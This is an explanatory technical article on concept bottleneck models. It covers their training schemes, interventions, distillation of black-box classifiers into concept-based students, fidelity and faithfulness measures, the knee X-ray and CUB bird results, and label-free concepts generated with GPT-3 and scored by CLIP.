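# Concept bottleneck models and the distillation of black-box classifiers into concept-based explanations

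## What is a concept bottleneck model, and what does it mean to distil a classifier into one?

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning classifier that first scores the input on a list of concepts, which are properties that people have named, such as "bone spur" or "striped chest", and then computes its answer from those scores alone. The list of scores is the bottleneck, because everything the second step receives from the input has to pass through it. Developers can train such a model directly on labelled examples, or they can train it to imitate an existing classifier whose workings nobody can read, in the hope that the imitation will explain the original.

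The standard example is a radiologist who uses a model to grade the severity of osteoarthritis in a knee X-ray. The model returns "severe", and she wants to know whether it detected a bone spur and what grade it would have returned if it had not. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) starts from questions like these because the usual image classifier cannot answer them. That classifier is an end-to-end model, meaning one network trained to go from pixels straight to the grade, and nobody has tied any of its internal quantities to bone spurs.

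### The two steps

Koh and colleagues write the model as $f(g(x))$. The concept predictor $g$ maps the input $x$, here an X-ray, to $k$ concept scores, and the label predictor $f$ maps those scores to the final answer. Training requires examples annotated with both the true concepts and the true label, but at test time the model takes only the image as input. Developers can convert almost any neural network into a concept bottleneck model by resizing one of its layers to $k$ units, one per concept, and adding a penalty when a unit's output differs from the true value of its concept. They can train $g$ and $f$ separately, one after the other, or together.

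The radiologist can now read the score for "bone spur". If she recognises the spur as an artefact of the image, she can overwrite the score and let $f$ recompute the grade, which is called an intervention. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, give the example of a model that misses a sparrow's striped chest and names the wrong species. When a user switches "striped chest" on, the model names the right one.

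In a concept bottleneck model, $f$ must predict the answer from the concept scores alone. Some networks output concepts alongside the answer, so editing a concept doesn't change the answer. Others give $f$ the image as well as the concept scores, which creates a side channel. If the radiologist deletes the bone spur from the scores, evidence of it still reaches $f$ through the image.

An intervention also acts on the model, not on the knee. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might be highly correlated with arthritis without causing it. A model can still use swelling to predict the grade, and correcting a wrong swelling score can make that prediction more accurate, even if reducing the swelling would not affect the disease. So the answer to "what if there had been no bone spur?" describes how the model computes the grade. It is useful to the radiologist only to the extent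 that the "bone spur" score tracks bone spurs and is free of leakage, meaning other information carried in the score.

### Reading concepts from a finished model

Another method, probing, leaves the end-to-end model unchanged. Researchers train a small classifier to recover a concept, such as bone spurs, from the model's activations, which are the numbers its internal layers compute. The best-known variant for images uses concept activation vectors and comes from Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*.

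To build a vector for "striped", an analyst collects photographs of striped things (some of their experiments used about 30) and a set of random photographs, runs both sets through the network, and records the activations at one layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets. The vector perpendicular to its boundary, pointing to the striped side, is the concept activation vector $v$. The next step is to ask what happens to the network's zebra score when the activations move slightly in that direction. If $a(x)$ stands for the activations and $h$ for the part of the network that turns them into the zebra score, the sensitivity is the directional derivative

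$$S(x) = \nabla h(a(x)) \cdot v.$$

Kim and colleagues report the fraction of zebra photographs for which $S(x)$ is positive. Random photographs also yield a vector, but it is meaningless. To filter out such vectors, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with many different random sets, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from one half.

A probe can succeed on information that the network never uses. In their survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) point out that researchers train the probe independently of the network, so it may pick up a mere correlation between activations and concept. The directional derivative partly answers this objection because it measures how the output responds. But as Koh and colleagues argue, even when a direction predicts a concept well, it is unclear how to change the activations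 so that only this concept changes.

Koh and colleagues also found that probes recovered the concepts less accurately than bottleneck models did. On bird photographs, linear probes on an end-to-end network got about 9% of concepts wrong, against 3% for a bottleneck model, and on knee X-rays the typical error in a concept's standardised grade was 0.68 against 0.53. Part of the gap arises because the body of the end-to-end network had never trained on concept labels. They advise training with the concepts whenever practitioners can list them beforehand. But a bottleneck model trained from scratch is a different model from the network that a hospital already runs, so its concepts don't explain that network. Distillation is one attempt to connect the two models.

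### Distillation and its two purposes

In knowledge distillation, developers train one model, the student, to reproduce the scores of an already trained classifier, the teacher, instead of the true labels. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They credit Rich Caruana and collaborators with showing earlier that one small model can acquire what a large collection of models has learned.

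Scores contain more than labels do. The label of a photograph is "BMW" and nothing else. The teacher's probabilities also rank "garbage truck" far above "carrot", tiny as both are, and such rankings reveal how the teacher generalises. To keep the tiny values from vanishing in training, Hinton and colleagues divide the teacher's raw scores $z_i$ by a "temperature" $T$ before turning them into probabilities:

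$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

At $T=1$ this is the ordinary output, and higher values flatten it. They tested the method on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 test errors, and a smaller one trained only on the labels made 146. When the small network was also trained to match the large one's outputs at $T=20$, it made 74. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the small network's training images, so it could learn about 3s only from the probability that the large network gave to "3" on images of other digits. After they adjusted one number in its output layer, the small network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set.

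The student can be a concept bottleneck model rather than another opaque network. There are two quite different reasons to train such a student.

The first reason is to get a more accurate interpretable model, which replaces the teacher after training. *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (2022) pursues this aim. In its simplest variant, developers keep the training data but replace the true labels with the teacher's probabilities. The second reason is to explain a teacher that stays in use. Kim and colleagues note that switching to an inherently interpretable model can be costly for people who already have a high-performing one. Those people keep using the teacher to make decisions and use the student to explain them.

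Whether the student should copy the teacher's mistakes depends on whether it is meant to replace the teacher or explain it. Hinton and colleagues recommend adding a small term that pulls the student towards the true labels, since a student that cannot match the teacher exactly should err towards the correct answer. The banking paper describes a stronger correction called "probability shift". Wherever the teacher was wrong, it exchanges the probabilities the teacher gave to the true class and the predicted class. Both corrections make sense if the student will replace the teacher, but they are harmful if it is meant to explain the teacher, because a student that corrects wrong decisions cannot account for them, and those are often the decisions a user most wants explained.

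### Four things to measure

The two purposes require different measurements. Task accuracy is how often the final answer matches the true label. Concept accuracy is how often the concept scores match the true concepts. Fidelity is how closely the student's outputs match the teacher's, usually on test examples that neither model was trained on. Faithfulness is whether an explanation describes what produced the prediction.

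The films below are invented. The student has one concept, "bone spur", and its label predictor returns "severe" whenever the score for that concept is yes. The last column shows whether the film has the stamp of a hospital's specialist clinic.

| Film | True bone spur | Student's bone-spur score | True grade | Teacher's grade | Student's grade | Clinic stamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | severe | severe | severe | yes |
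| B | no | no | mild | mild | mild | no |
| C | yes | yes | mild | severe | severe | yes |
| D | no | yes | severe | severe | severe | yes |
| E | no | no | severe | mild | mild | no |

The student grades films A, B and D correctly, so its task accuracy is three out of five. Its concept score is wrong only on D, which makes concept accuracy four out of five. Its grades match the teacher's on every film, so fidelity is five out of five.

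Suppose the teacher grades by the stamp and not the bone. The student's explanation of film A, "severe, because of a bone spur", is then false as a description of the teacher. Covering the stamp would change the teacher's grade to "mild", even with the spur still visible. Comparing the two columns of grades could not have revealed this. The explanation correctly describes the student's last step, since $f$ did compute "severe" from the spur score. But film D casts some doubt even on that description, because its spur score is yes although the film has the stamp and no spur.

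Researchers use "faithfulness" in different ways. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies the term only to the concept predictor and treats leakage separately, because a model can have an unfaithful predictor without leakage, or leakage without an unfaithful predictor. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses it more broadly, requiring the model to detect the concepts accurately and each score to represent only its intended concept. Meeting either standard does not show that a student is faithful to its teacher.

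Developers also cannot infer fidelity from a student's accuracy. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) reports that some students' predictions differed widely from their teachers', even though the students had the capacity to match them perfectly. When the student and teacher had the same design, the student sometimes generalised better because it matched the teacher poorly. When the teacher was a large ensemble, however, fidelity and accuracy rose together. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) finds only a weak correlation between a student's performance and its agreement with the teacher.

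### From attribute classifiers to concept bottlenecks

The two-step design predates the term "concept bottleneck model". Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) used it in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification* to decide whether two photographs show the same person. They trained 65 classifiers for describable attributes such as "smiling", "gray hair" and "round jaw", and a final classifier compared the two lists of scores. On the standard benchmark, their error rate was about 24% lower than that of the best earlier method. Collecting labels was the limiting step. Online workers supplied more than 125,000 confirmed labels over a month, at a cost of just under $5,000.

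Kumar and colleagues had already noticed that many cues to identity are hard to describe concisely, so they built a second set of classifiers that scored how closely a region of a face resembled the same region in particular reference people. This set needed no attribute labels and did slightly better than the first, cutting error by 26%. The two sets together cut it by 32%.

*Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer* (Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, 2009) used an attribute layer to recognise animals for which it had no training images, which ordinary classifiers could not do. Because the attributes apply across species, a system could learn them from some animals and then recognise another from its description. The dataset had 50 animal classes, 85 attributes and over 30,000 images.

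End-to-end neural networks soon overtook such systems in accuracy. On the bird dataset described below, its creators' 2011 baseline, built on hand-designed image features, identified the right species in 10.3% of uncropped photographs. The end-to-end network that Koh and colleagues trained for comparison in 2020 reached about 82%. Concept-based models remained in use mainly where training examples were scarce, and many researchers came to believe that interpretable concepts reduced accuracy. Around 2018 the design reappeared in tools for specific tasks, such as diagnosing retinal disease. Koh and colleagues then turned it into a general method, gave it its present name, and made intervention central to it.

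### Knees and birds

Koh and colleagues tested their models on two datasets that later research often reuses. The knee X-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which enrolled 4,796 people aged 45 to 79 and X-rayed both knees every year, according to the NYU Data Catalog's *Osteoarthritis Initiative* entry. The version used for concept bottleneck models has 36,369 observations, each of one knee at one visit. The label is the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a standard measure of osteoarthritis severity. Radiologists also assessed 18 other features, and Koh and colleagues dropped the eight that were absent from at least 95% of the training data. The remaining ten are bone spurs and hardened bone at four sites each, and narrowing of the joint space on the inner and outer sides.

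These concepts suit the method unusually well because radiologists use them directly to assign the grade. Each film also has its own concept labels, so two knees with the same grade can have different ones. However, the study assessed most of the features only in participants who reached grade 2 in at least one knee, and the dataset records zeros for everyone else. Koh and colleagues therefore merged grades 0 and 1, which could not have been distinguished using the concepts.

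The other dataset is Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, or CUB. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, collected 11,788 photographs of 200 species from Flickr and had online workers mark 312 yes-or-no attributes on each, most of them the colour, pattern or shape of a body part. Caltech warns on the dataset's page that some of the photographs also appear in ImageNet, an image collection that developers commonly use to pretrain networks. A pretrained network may therefore have already been trained on some of the test photographs.

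Only one worker labelled the attributes of each photograph, and none of these workers was a bird expert. Koh and colleagues resolved disagreements by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows are labelled as having black wings, every crow gets that label. They then kept the attributes present in at least ten species, which left 112. Most later work uses this set. The vote removes noise, but it also removes real differences between males and females or between young and old birds. It can also label a bird's legs as grey when the photograph doesn't show them.

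Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, measured the effect of the vote. The species-level labels agree with the original judgements on about 82% of image-attribute pairs, and on only 84% when the workers were most certain. Because all photographs of a species now share one list of attributes, a model that recognises the species can score 100% on concept accuracy by reproducing that list, without detecting the attributes in the photograph. Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers on the original per-photograph attributes alone, with no image, and the best identified the species 37.5% of the time. That is less than half of what the end-to-end network achieved on the same birds, though it is not a strict ceiling, because the judgements are noisy and a yes or no cannot record the degrees of a colour that a photograph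 can show.

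## How is a concept bottleneck trained, and how well did the first ones work?

Each training example for a concept bottleneck model consists of an input $x$, a list $c$ of $k$ true concept values, and a true label $y$. Developers can train the label predictor $f$ on the true concept values or on the concept predictor $g$'s scores, which contain mistakes. They can also choose whether errors in the predicted label change $g$. Koh and colleagues named and compared three schemes that differ in these choices, and later papers still use those names.

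### Three training schemes

All three schemes use two loss functions. $L_C$ measures how far a concept score is from its true value, and $L_Y$ measures how far the answer is from the true label. For the knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues used squared error for both. For the birds they used cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer.

The independent bottleneck learns its two parts separately. Writing $i$ for the example and $j$ for the concept,

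$$\hat g=\arg\min_g \sum_{i,j} L_C\big(g_j(x_i),c_{ij}\big), \qquad \hat f=\arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c_i),y_i\big).$$

Here $f$ is trained on the true concepts. These are unavailable at test time, so its input is the predicted concepts $\hat g(x)$, which it was not trained on.

The sequential bottleneck removes this mismatch. Developers train $\hat g$ exactly as before, freeze it, and then train $f$ on its output:

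$$\hat f=\arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat g(x_i)),y_i\big).$$

If $\hat g$ is unreliable on leg colour, $f$ can learn to give leg colour little weight. However, $f$ no longer learns the relation between the true concepts and the label. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) therefore treats sequential training as a compromise in which $f$ adapts to imperfect scores and $g$ is still trained without the label.

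The joint bottleneck adds that pressure. It trains both parts at once on a weighted sum:

$$\hat f,\hat g=\arg\min_{f,g}\sum_i\Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),y_i\big)+\lambda\sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x_i),c_{ij}\big)\Big].$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much concept errors count relative to label errors in training. Suppose one candidate model has a label loss of 0.50 and a total concept loss of 0.20, and another has 0.40 and 0.50. With $\lambda=1$ the weighted sums are 0.70 and 0.90, so training favors the first model. With $\lambda=0.1$ they are 0.52 and 0.45, so it favors the second, even though that model predicts the concepts less well. The second model has the lower sum whenever $\lambda$ is below $1/3$.

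As $\lambda$ approaches 0, the concept labels stop affecting training and the model becomes an ordinary end-to-end network. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the model becomes the sequential bottleneck, in which $g$ fits the concepts as well as it can and $f$ learns from $g$'s output.

Koh and colleagues picked the $\lambda$ that gave the best task accuracy on held-out data while concept accuracy stayed high, which was 1 for the knees and 0.01 for the birds. The formula sums over 112 bird concepts, so even at 0.01 they together count for about as much as the label. With $\lambda = 0.01$ on the knees, which have only ten concepts, the predicted concept scores drifted far enough from the true values that substituting the true values slightly increased the error.

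How much joint training harms the concepts seems to depend on the network. In the 2020 bird experiments, it did not measurably increase the concept error. Saralajew and colleagues used a network in which each concept score could depend only on a patch of 33 by 33 pixels. Adding the label loss to that network cut concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%, but a simple classifier could then identify the species from the concept scores in 55% of test photographs, up from 43%.

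### Logits, probabilities and one forward pass

Take a model that decides whether a photograph shows a crow, using two concepts, "black wings" and "red belly". The concept predictor gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2. The label predictor has weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −0.5, so it computes

$$2(0.9)-1(0.2)-0.5=1.1, \qquad \sigma(1.1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-1.1}}\approx 0.75.$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The model gives "crow" a probability of 75%, and a user can see that black wings added 1.8 to the sum and the low score for a red belly subtracted 0.2. With the true values 1 and 0 in place of the scores, the sum would have been 1.5 and the probability 82%. An independent bottleneck trains $f$ on inputs like (1, 0) and then runs it on inputs like (0.9, 0.2), so its answers can shift even when every concept score is on the correct side of 0.5.

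The 2020 bird model computes 200 such sums, one per species, each over 112 concepts. For the knees, Koh and colleagues used a small three-layer network for $f$. Its weights cannot be read this way, but a radiologist can still change a concept score and see how the grade responds.

The concept probabilities also come from a sigmoid. Its inputs, called logits, were about 2.2 and −1.4 in the example. A developer can feed $f$ either the probabilities or the logits, and the choice changes what $f$ has to learn. With the weights above, the logits would give a sum of 5.3 and a probability above 99%.

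Koh and colleagues connected $f$ to the logits in their sequential and joint bird models. When they switched a joint model to probabilities, its species error rose from 0.199 to 0.224. They suspect that squeezing the logits into probabilities makes training harder. Another possible reason is that logits carry more information. Logits of 5 and 10 both mean "almost certainly present" and are nearly identical as probabilities, but $f$ can use the difference between the logits. In *Learning to Receive Help*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison on five image tasks. Logits did better on four, including birds (78.2% accuracy against 75.0%), and about as well as probabilities on the fifth, which used photographs of celebrities.

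Probabilities are easier to correct than logits. A user who knows that the wings are black can set the probability to 1, but no logit is an equally natural choice. Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of that concept's logits in the training data for "present" and the 5th for "absent". Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022) passed probabilities to $f$ in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, where the model asks people for concept values.

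### Results on knees and birds

For both tasks, Koh and colleagues started from networks pretrained on ImageNet. They split the knee data by patient, so that no one's knees appeared in both training and test. The training set had 21,340 observations from 2,456 people, and the final test set had 11,320 from 1,295 people. The model predicts the knee grade as a number from 0 to 3, and its error is measured by the root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and actual grades. For the birds, the error is the fraction of test photographs the model assigned to the wrong species.

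The standard model, used for comparison, has the same architecture but is trained on the label alone. The multitask model also learns to predict the concepts, but as a second output beside the label, so it doesn't use the predicted concepts to predict the label.

| Model | Knee grade error (RMSE) | Knee concept error (RMSE) | Bird species error | Bird concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 0.240 | 0.034 |
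| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 0.243 | 0.034 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 0.199 | 0.031 |
| Standard | 0.441 | 0.680 (linear probe) | 0.175 | 0.093 (linear probe) |
| Multitask | 0.425 | – | 0.162 | – |

On the knee task, the sequential and joint models beat the standard model by about 5%, well more than the variation between training runs. The independent model's smaller lead is within that variation. On the bird task, all three did worse than the standard model. The sequential model made 39% more errors and the joint model 14% more. Koh and colleagues call these results "competitive", which is fair for the knee models and the joint bird model but generous for the other two bird models.

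The multitask model is arguably the better baseline for judging the bottleneck itself, because it was also trained on the concept labels. Compared with that model, the knee advantage nearly disappears (0.418 against 0.425, with overlapping error ranges), and the joint bird model's deficit grows from 2.4 percentage points to 3.7. So the knee models probably gained more from the extra labels than from the bottleneck. On the birds, the added error came from requiring the layer's 112 units to match the concepts rather than from the layer's narrowness, since a standard network had almost the same error without the layer (0.173) as with it.

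These numbers also depended on the set-up. In the 2023 rerun by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, the independent and sequential bird models reached 60.3% and 53.4% accuracy, whereas *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports about 70% for both.

The bottleneck models had lower concept errors than linear probes on the standard network, as the previous section described. On the birds, error rates make the probes look better than they are, because most attributes are absent from most birds and a model can usually be right by predicting "absent". The F1 score corrects for this by combining the share of predicted attributes that are present with the share of present attributes that the model predicts. The bottleneck models scored 0.92 and the probes 0.77. Koh and colleagues also probed a self-explaining neural network, a design that learns its own supposedly interpretable features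 without concept labels. On the knees, its concept error was 0.676, no better than the standard network's.

### One list of concepts per species

The bird results need careful interpretation because Koh and colleagues gave all photographs of a species the same concept labels, chosen by majority vote. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) keeps this practice on the grounds that the original labels are too noisy and that voting improves overall performance, but cautions that the practice may make models less fair in some cases.

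Its first effect is on $f$. In the independent scheme, the thousands of training photographs give $f$ only 200 different concept lists, each always paired with the same species, so $f$ just learns which list goes with which species. Given a perfect list, it could name the species every time, so the 24% error comes essentially from mistakes in $g$. A concept error of 0.034 means about four wrong entries in a list of 112, which is evidently often enough to make $f$ name the wrong species.

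The second effect is on what "concept accuracy" measures. A model that reported what the workers had marked on each photograph would match the species lists on only about 82% of entries, but the 2020 models scored about 97%. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a model can score far above 82% only by recognising the species and filling in its typical features, including parts that the photograph doesn't show. The workers made mistakes, so a more careful labeller might match the lists somewhat more often, but seems unlikely to reach 97% because some of the listed parts are out of view.

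They also trained their own joint bottleneck model on each kind of label. Trained on the species lists, it matched the lists on 95% of entries but matched the judgements of individual photographs on only 81%, and it named the right species 72.6% of the time. Trained on the individual judgements, it named the right species only 58.2% of the time. Some of that drop is due to noisier labels. The rest suggests that the concept labels from the species lists had been giving the model information about the correct species.

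The knee labels don't have this defect, because each film has its own, but they have a milder, related one. For people who never reached grade 2, most concept values are zeros inferred from the low grades rather than from a reading of the film. This makes the concepts look somewhat more predictive of the grade than they would if every value came from a radiologist's observation.

### Less data and new backgrounds

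Koh and colleagues retrained the models on random subsets of the data to see how many examples each needed. On the knee data, a sequential bottleneck trained on about 25% of the examples did as well as the standard model trained on all of them. There was no such reduction on the bird data. The joint and standard models outperformed the sequential and independent models at every dataset size, and the joint model did slightly better than the standard one only when data were scarce.

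Although the bottleneck's training set has only a quarter of the films, it contains nearly three times as many labels as the full set of grades, because each film needs ten concept values as well as a grade. Whether this saves money depends on the relative cost of films and labels. Koh and colleagues point out that a new training example in medicine may require an invasive or costly procedure, while a doctor who already has the film open can add a few annotations cheaply.

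They then tested whether a bottleneck protects a model from misleading backgrounds. A network can learn to recognise a species partly by its habitat, and then fail when the bird appears elsewhere. For an extreme case, they cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto scenes from another image collection. In training, each species had its own kind of scene, so all robins might appear against the sky. At test time they shuffled the pairing, so the robins might all appear on grassy plains instead.

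The standard model misclassified the species in 62.7% of the test images, compared with 48.2% for the joint and independent bottlenecks and 49.6% for the sequential one. The bottlenecks' concept errors were about 0.07, roughly double those on the original photographs.

Koh and colleagues' explanation is that species share concepts. A robin always appears against the sky, so "sky" is an excellent clue to "robin". But every concept in the set belongs to at least ten species, so black wings appear against at least ten kinds of scene, and no single scene is a good clue to them.

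However, a network could still have learned every concept from the background, because each scene went with one species and each species with one list of concepts. It would have had to memorise which scenes go with black wings, for example, which is more to learn than "sky means robin". The networks seem to have learned some of this, since they were still wrong about half the time. Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and don't expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust. Sharing concepts between species would not protect against a background that goes with the concept itself, such as water behind every bird with webbed feet.

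### When a bottleneck should help, in a linear model

Koh and colleagues analysed a simple, solvable case to understand when a bottleneck can be more accurate than a standard model, as it was on the knee data. The input consists of $d$ normally distributed numbers. Each of the $k$ concepts is a weighted sum of them plus noise with variance $\sigma_C^2$, and the label is a weighted sum of the concepts plus noise with variance $\sigma_Y^2$. The standard model regresses the label directly on the input. The independent bottleneck uses one regression from input to concepts and another from concepts to label, each fitted to its own $n$ examples.

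No model can predict the noise, so the comparison concerns the excess error, which is the amount by which a model's mean squared error exceeds that of the best possible predictor. In ordinary least squares, each coefficient adds roughly the noise variance divided by $n$. The standard model estimates $d$ coefficients in the presence of both noises, so its excess is about $d(\sigma_Y^2+\sigma_C^2)/n$. In the bottleneck, the label noise affects only the $k$ coefficients of the second step, which add at most about $k\sigma_Y^2/n$. The first step adds $d\sigma_C^2/n$. It does not add $k$ times as much, because the analysis scales the concepts' weights so that their squares sum to 1. Dividing the two totals gives the bound, which holds as $n$ goes to infinity:

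$$\frac{\text{excess error of the bottleneck}}{\text{excess error of the standard model}}\;\le\;\frac{k\,\sigma_Y^2+d\,\sigma_C^2}{d\,(\sigma_Y^2+\sigma_C^2)}.$$

With 1,000 input dimensions, 10 concepts, label noise of 1 and concept noise of 0.1, the bound is $(10+100)/1100=0.1$, so the bottleneck has at most a tenth of the standard model's excess error. If the label noise is 0.1 and the concept noise is 1, the bound is 0.91 and there may be almost nothing to gain. A bottleneck therefore helps most when the concepts are far fewer than the input dimensions and much less noisy than the label.

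The advantage also matters mainly when data are limited. In the favourable case, the unavoidable error is 1.1. With 10,000 examples, the standard model's error is about 0.12 above that and the bottleneck's is about 0.01 above it, so the bottleneck's total error is 9% lower. With 100,000 examples, the difference is under 1%.

This analysis assumes that the label depends on the input only through the concepts, so the bottleneck never does worse than the standard model when there are fewer concepts than input dimensions. If the label also depended on something in the input that no concept captures, the bottleneck would have an error that more data could not remove, while the standard model's excess error would still shrink towards zero. The bound therefore doesn't show how much a missing concept would hurt accuracy.

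It also covers only independent training. Hayashi and Sawada (2023) analysed joint training of linear networks in *Bayesian Generalization Error in Linear Neural Networks with Concept Bottleneck Structure*. They found that for a network with $m$ outputs and large $n$, the expected error is about $(d+m)k/2n$, which grows in proportion to the number of concepts. Their measure includes errors in the concepts as well as in the label, which is one reason each extra concept adds so much more error than in the earlier bound.

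The knee data only partly fit the favourable case. There were far fewer concepts (ten) than pixels in an X-ray (262,144). But two radiologists read each grade, and a third settled certain disagreements, whereas eight of the ten concepts came from a single reader, so there is little reason to think the concepts were less noisy than the grades. With equal noise, the bound is about one half, which would still be a real improvement, but the bound is for linear regression and may not hold for deep networks trained on images.

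## Where do concepts come from when no one has labelled them?

For the first concept bottleneck models, people had to write a list of concepts and then judge every training example against it. Judging the examples takes much more work than writing the list. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs, and *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes a bottleneck for it with 4,505 concepts. Labelling every photograph for every concept by hand would take about 5.8 billion yes-or-no judgements. Medical datasets are smaller, but each judgement needs a specialist.

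Researchers have therefore given both jobs to pretrained models and can now build a bottleneck for almost any set of classes in a few hours. But this removes the only step in which a person looked at the photograph and confirmed that a concept, such as the bird's red head, was present.

### A language model writes the list and CLIP scores it

The usual scorer is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and their captions. It consists of an image encoder $E_I$ and a text encoder $E_T$. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and training made the embeddings of an image and its own caption point in similar directions. The score of concept $t$ for image $x$ is the dot product

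$$P(x,t)=E_I(x)\cdot E_T(t).$$

This score is not a probability. Oikarinen and colleagues treated a concept as absent from a whole dataset if its five highest scores averaged below a cut-off of between 0.25 and 0.28, so 0.3 can be a high score. The score also doesn't separate what an image shows from what usually goes with it, so a photograph of a car may match "a steering wheel" even when no steering wheel is visible.

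Label-free concept bottleneck models take their concepts from GPT-3, a language model prompted for the most important features of each class, the things people commonly see around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. Earlier, post-hoc concept bottleneck models had taken concepts from ConceptNet, a database of everyday associations. ConceptNet failed on birds because it has nothing useful on classes such as "Groove billed Ani". A label-free model identified 2% of birds correctly with ConceptNet's concepts and 74% with GPT-3's.

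GPT-3's answers are noisy, so the method runs them through five filters. The table shows the effect of these filters on the 177 concepts that GPT-3 proposed for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cat, deer and truck.

| The filter removes a concept if | Examples removed | Concepts left |
|---|---|---|
| it is longer than 30 characters | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" | 174 |
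| its text similarity to a class name exceeds 0.85 | "a car", "truck driver" | 164 |
| its text similarity to another concept exceeds 0.9 | "4 wheels", "the ocean" | 154 |
| CLIP finds no good example in the training images | "legs", "passengers" | 147 |
| the trained model reproduces CLIP's scores poorly | "a house", "a wheel" | 142 |

Removing "legs" is odd for a dataset full of horses and deer. That filter tests whether CLIP responds to a phrase, which is not quite the same as testing whether the images show what the phrase describes.

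The model does not use CLIP's scores directly. It has its own backbone, and a linear layer on top of the backbone learns one unit per concept. Let $q$ be the list of a unit's outputs on all training images and $p$ the list of CLIP's scores for its concept. After rescaling both to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which gives $\bar q$ and $\bar p$, training maximises

$$\text{sim}(q,p)=\frac{\bar q^{\,3}\cdot\bar p^{\,3}}{\lVert\bar q^{\,3}\rVert\,\lVert\bar p^{\,3}\rVert},$$

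where the cube applies to each entry. An image three standard deviations above the mean enters as 27 and an image one standard deviation above as 1. The unit therefore has to agree with CLIP mainly about the clearest examples, and its middling values are much less constrained. The last filter drops any unit that scores below 0.45 on held-out images. The procedure is itself a kind of distillation, in which the concept layer imitates CLIP, so CLIP's consistent mistakes become part of the target.

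The label predictor is a linear layer with only 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class. On ImageNet, the finished model reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for the original network.

Accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of the concepts, however. Without any filters, the CIFAR-10 model was slightly more accurate (86.6% against 86.3%), but its three largest weights for "automobile" were on "cars", "car" and "a car". When Oikarinen and colleagues ran GPT-3 again to get a new list of concepts for ImageNet, accuracy stayed within 0.1 percentage points, but the concepts and weights behind individual decisions could be quite different. When two such explanations differ, at least one must leave out concepts that would have worked equally well.

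### Choosing concepts that separate the classes

Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) automated the list further with LaBo, a method introduced in *Language in a Bottle*. They collected 500 GPT-3 sentences about each class, used a second language model to cut them into short phrases, and removed class names. By default LaBo keeps 50 phrases per class. It uses CLIP's scores as they are, so there is no concept predictor to train.

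Its selection rule rewards phrases that point to few classes. For each phrase $c$, LaBo averages CLIP's scores over the training images of each class $y$ and divides by the total over all classes, which gives shares $s_y$ that sum to 1. The phrase's discriminability is

$$D(c)=\sum_y s_y\log s_y.$$

With two classes, shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give $-0.33$, and equal shares give $-0.69$, so the phrase with unequal shares scores higher. A second term rewards coverage, so that every discarded phrase resembles one that LaBo kept. This prevents LaBo from choosing 50 wordings of "black wings".

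LaBo helps most when labelled images are scarce. Averaged over eleven datasets, it reached 63.4% accuracy with one training image per class, against 51.7% for a linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings. With all the training data, the linear classifier was ahead, 87.4% to 85.7%. LaBo starts training with a higher weight between each phrase and the class GPT-3 wrote it for, so the model has some of GPT-3's knowledge before training on any images.

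Both teams asked online workers whether the concepts fit the images, and the results look very different. Oikarinen and colleagues showed workers the ten images that most activated a unit and asked whether the unit's name described them. Workers agreed or strongly agreed in 76.4% of ratings, compared with 65.2% for ordinary units named by an automatic method. Four of the researchers also rated a sample without knowing which model the units came from. They were stricter than the workers but preferred the same model.

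Yang and colleagues asked workers to go through CLIP's ten top-ranked images for a phrase one by one and select those the phrase described. On average, workers selected only 14.1% of the images. Low-resolution images explain part of this, but the figure for the bird photographs was still only 15.6%. Judging images one by one is also a harder test than rating ten at once. More worryingly, workers selected more images, 22.5%, when LaBo picked the phrases at random, though those phrases gave lower task accuracy. Yang and colleagues suggest that the selection rule favours specific phrases, which are harder for CLIP to match to images.

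Neither study examined images with low or medium scores. A unit could pass Oikarinen and colleagues' test with ten good matches and still give most other photographs the wrong score.

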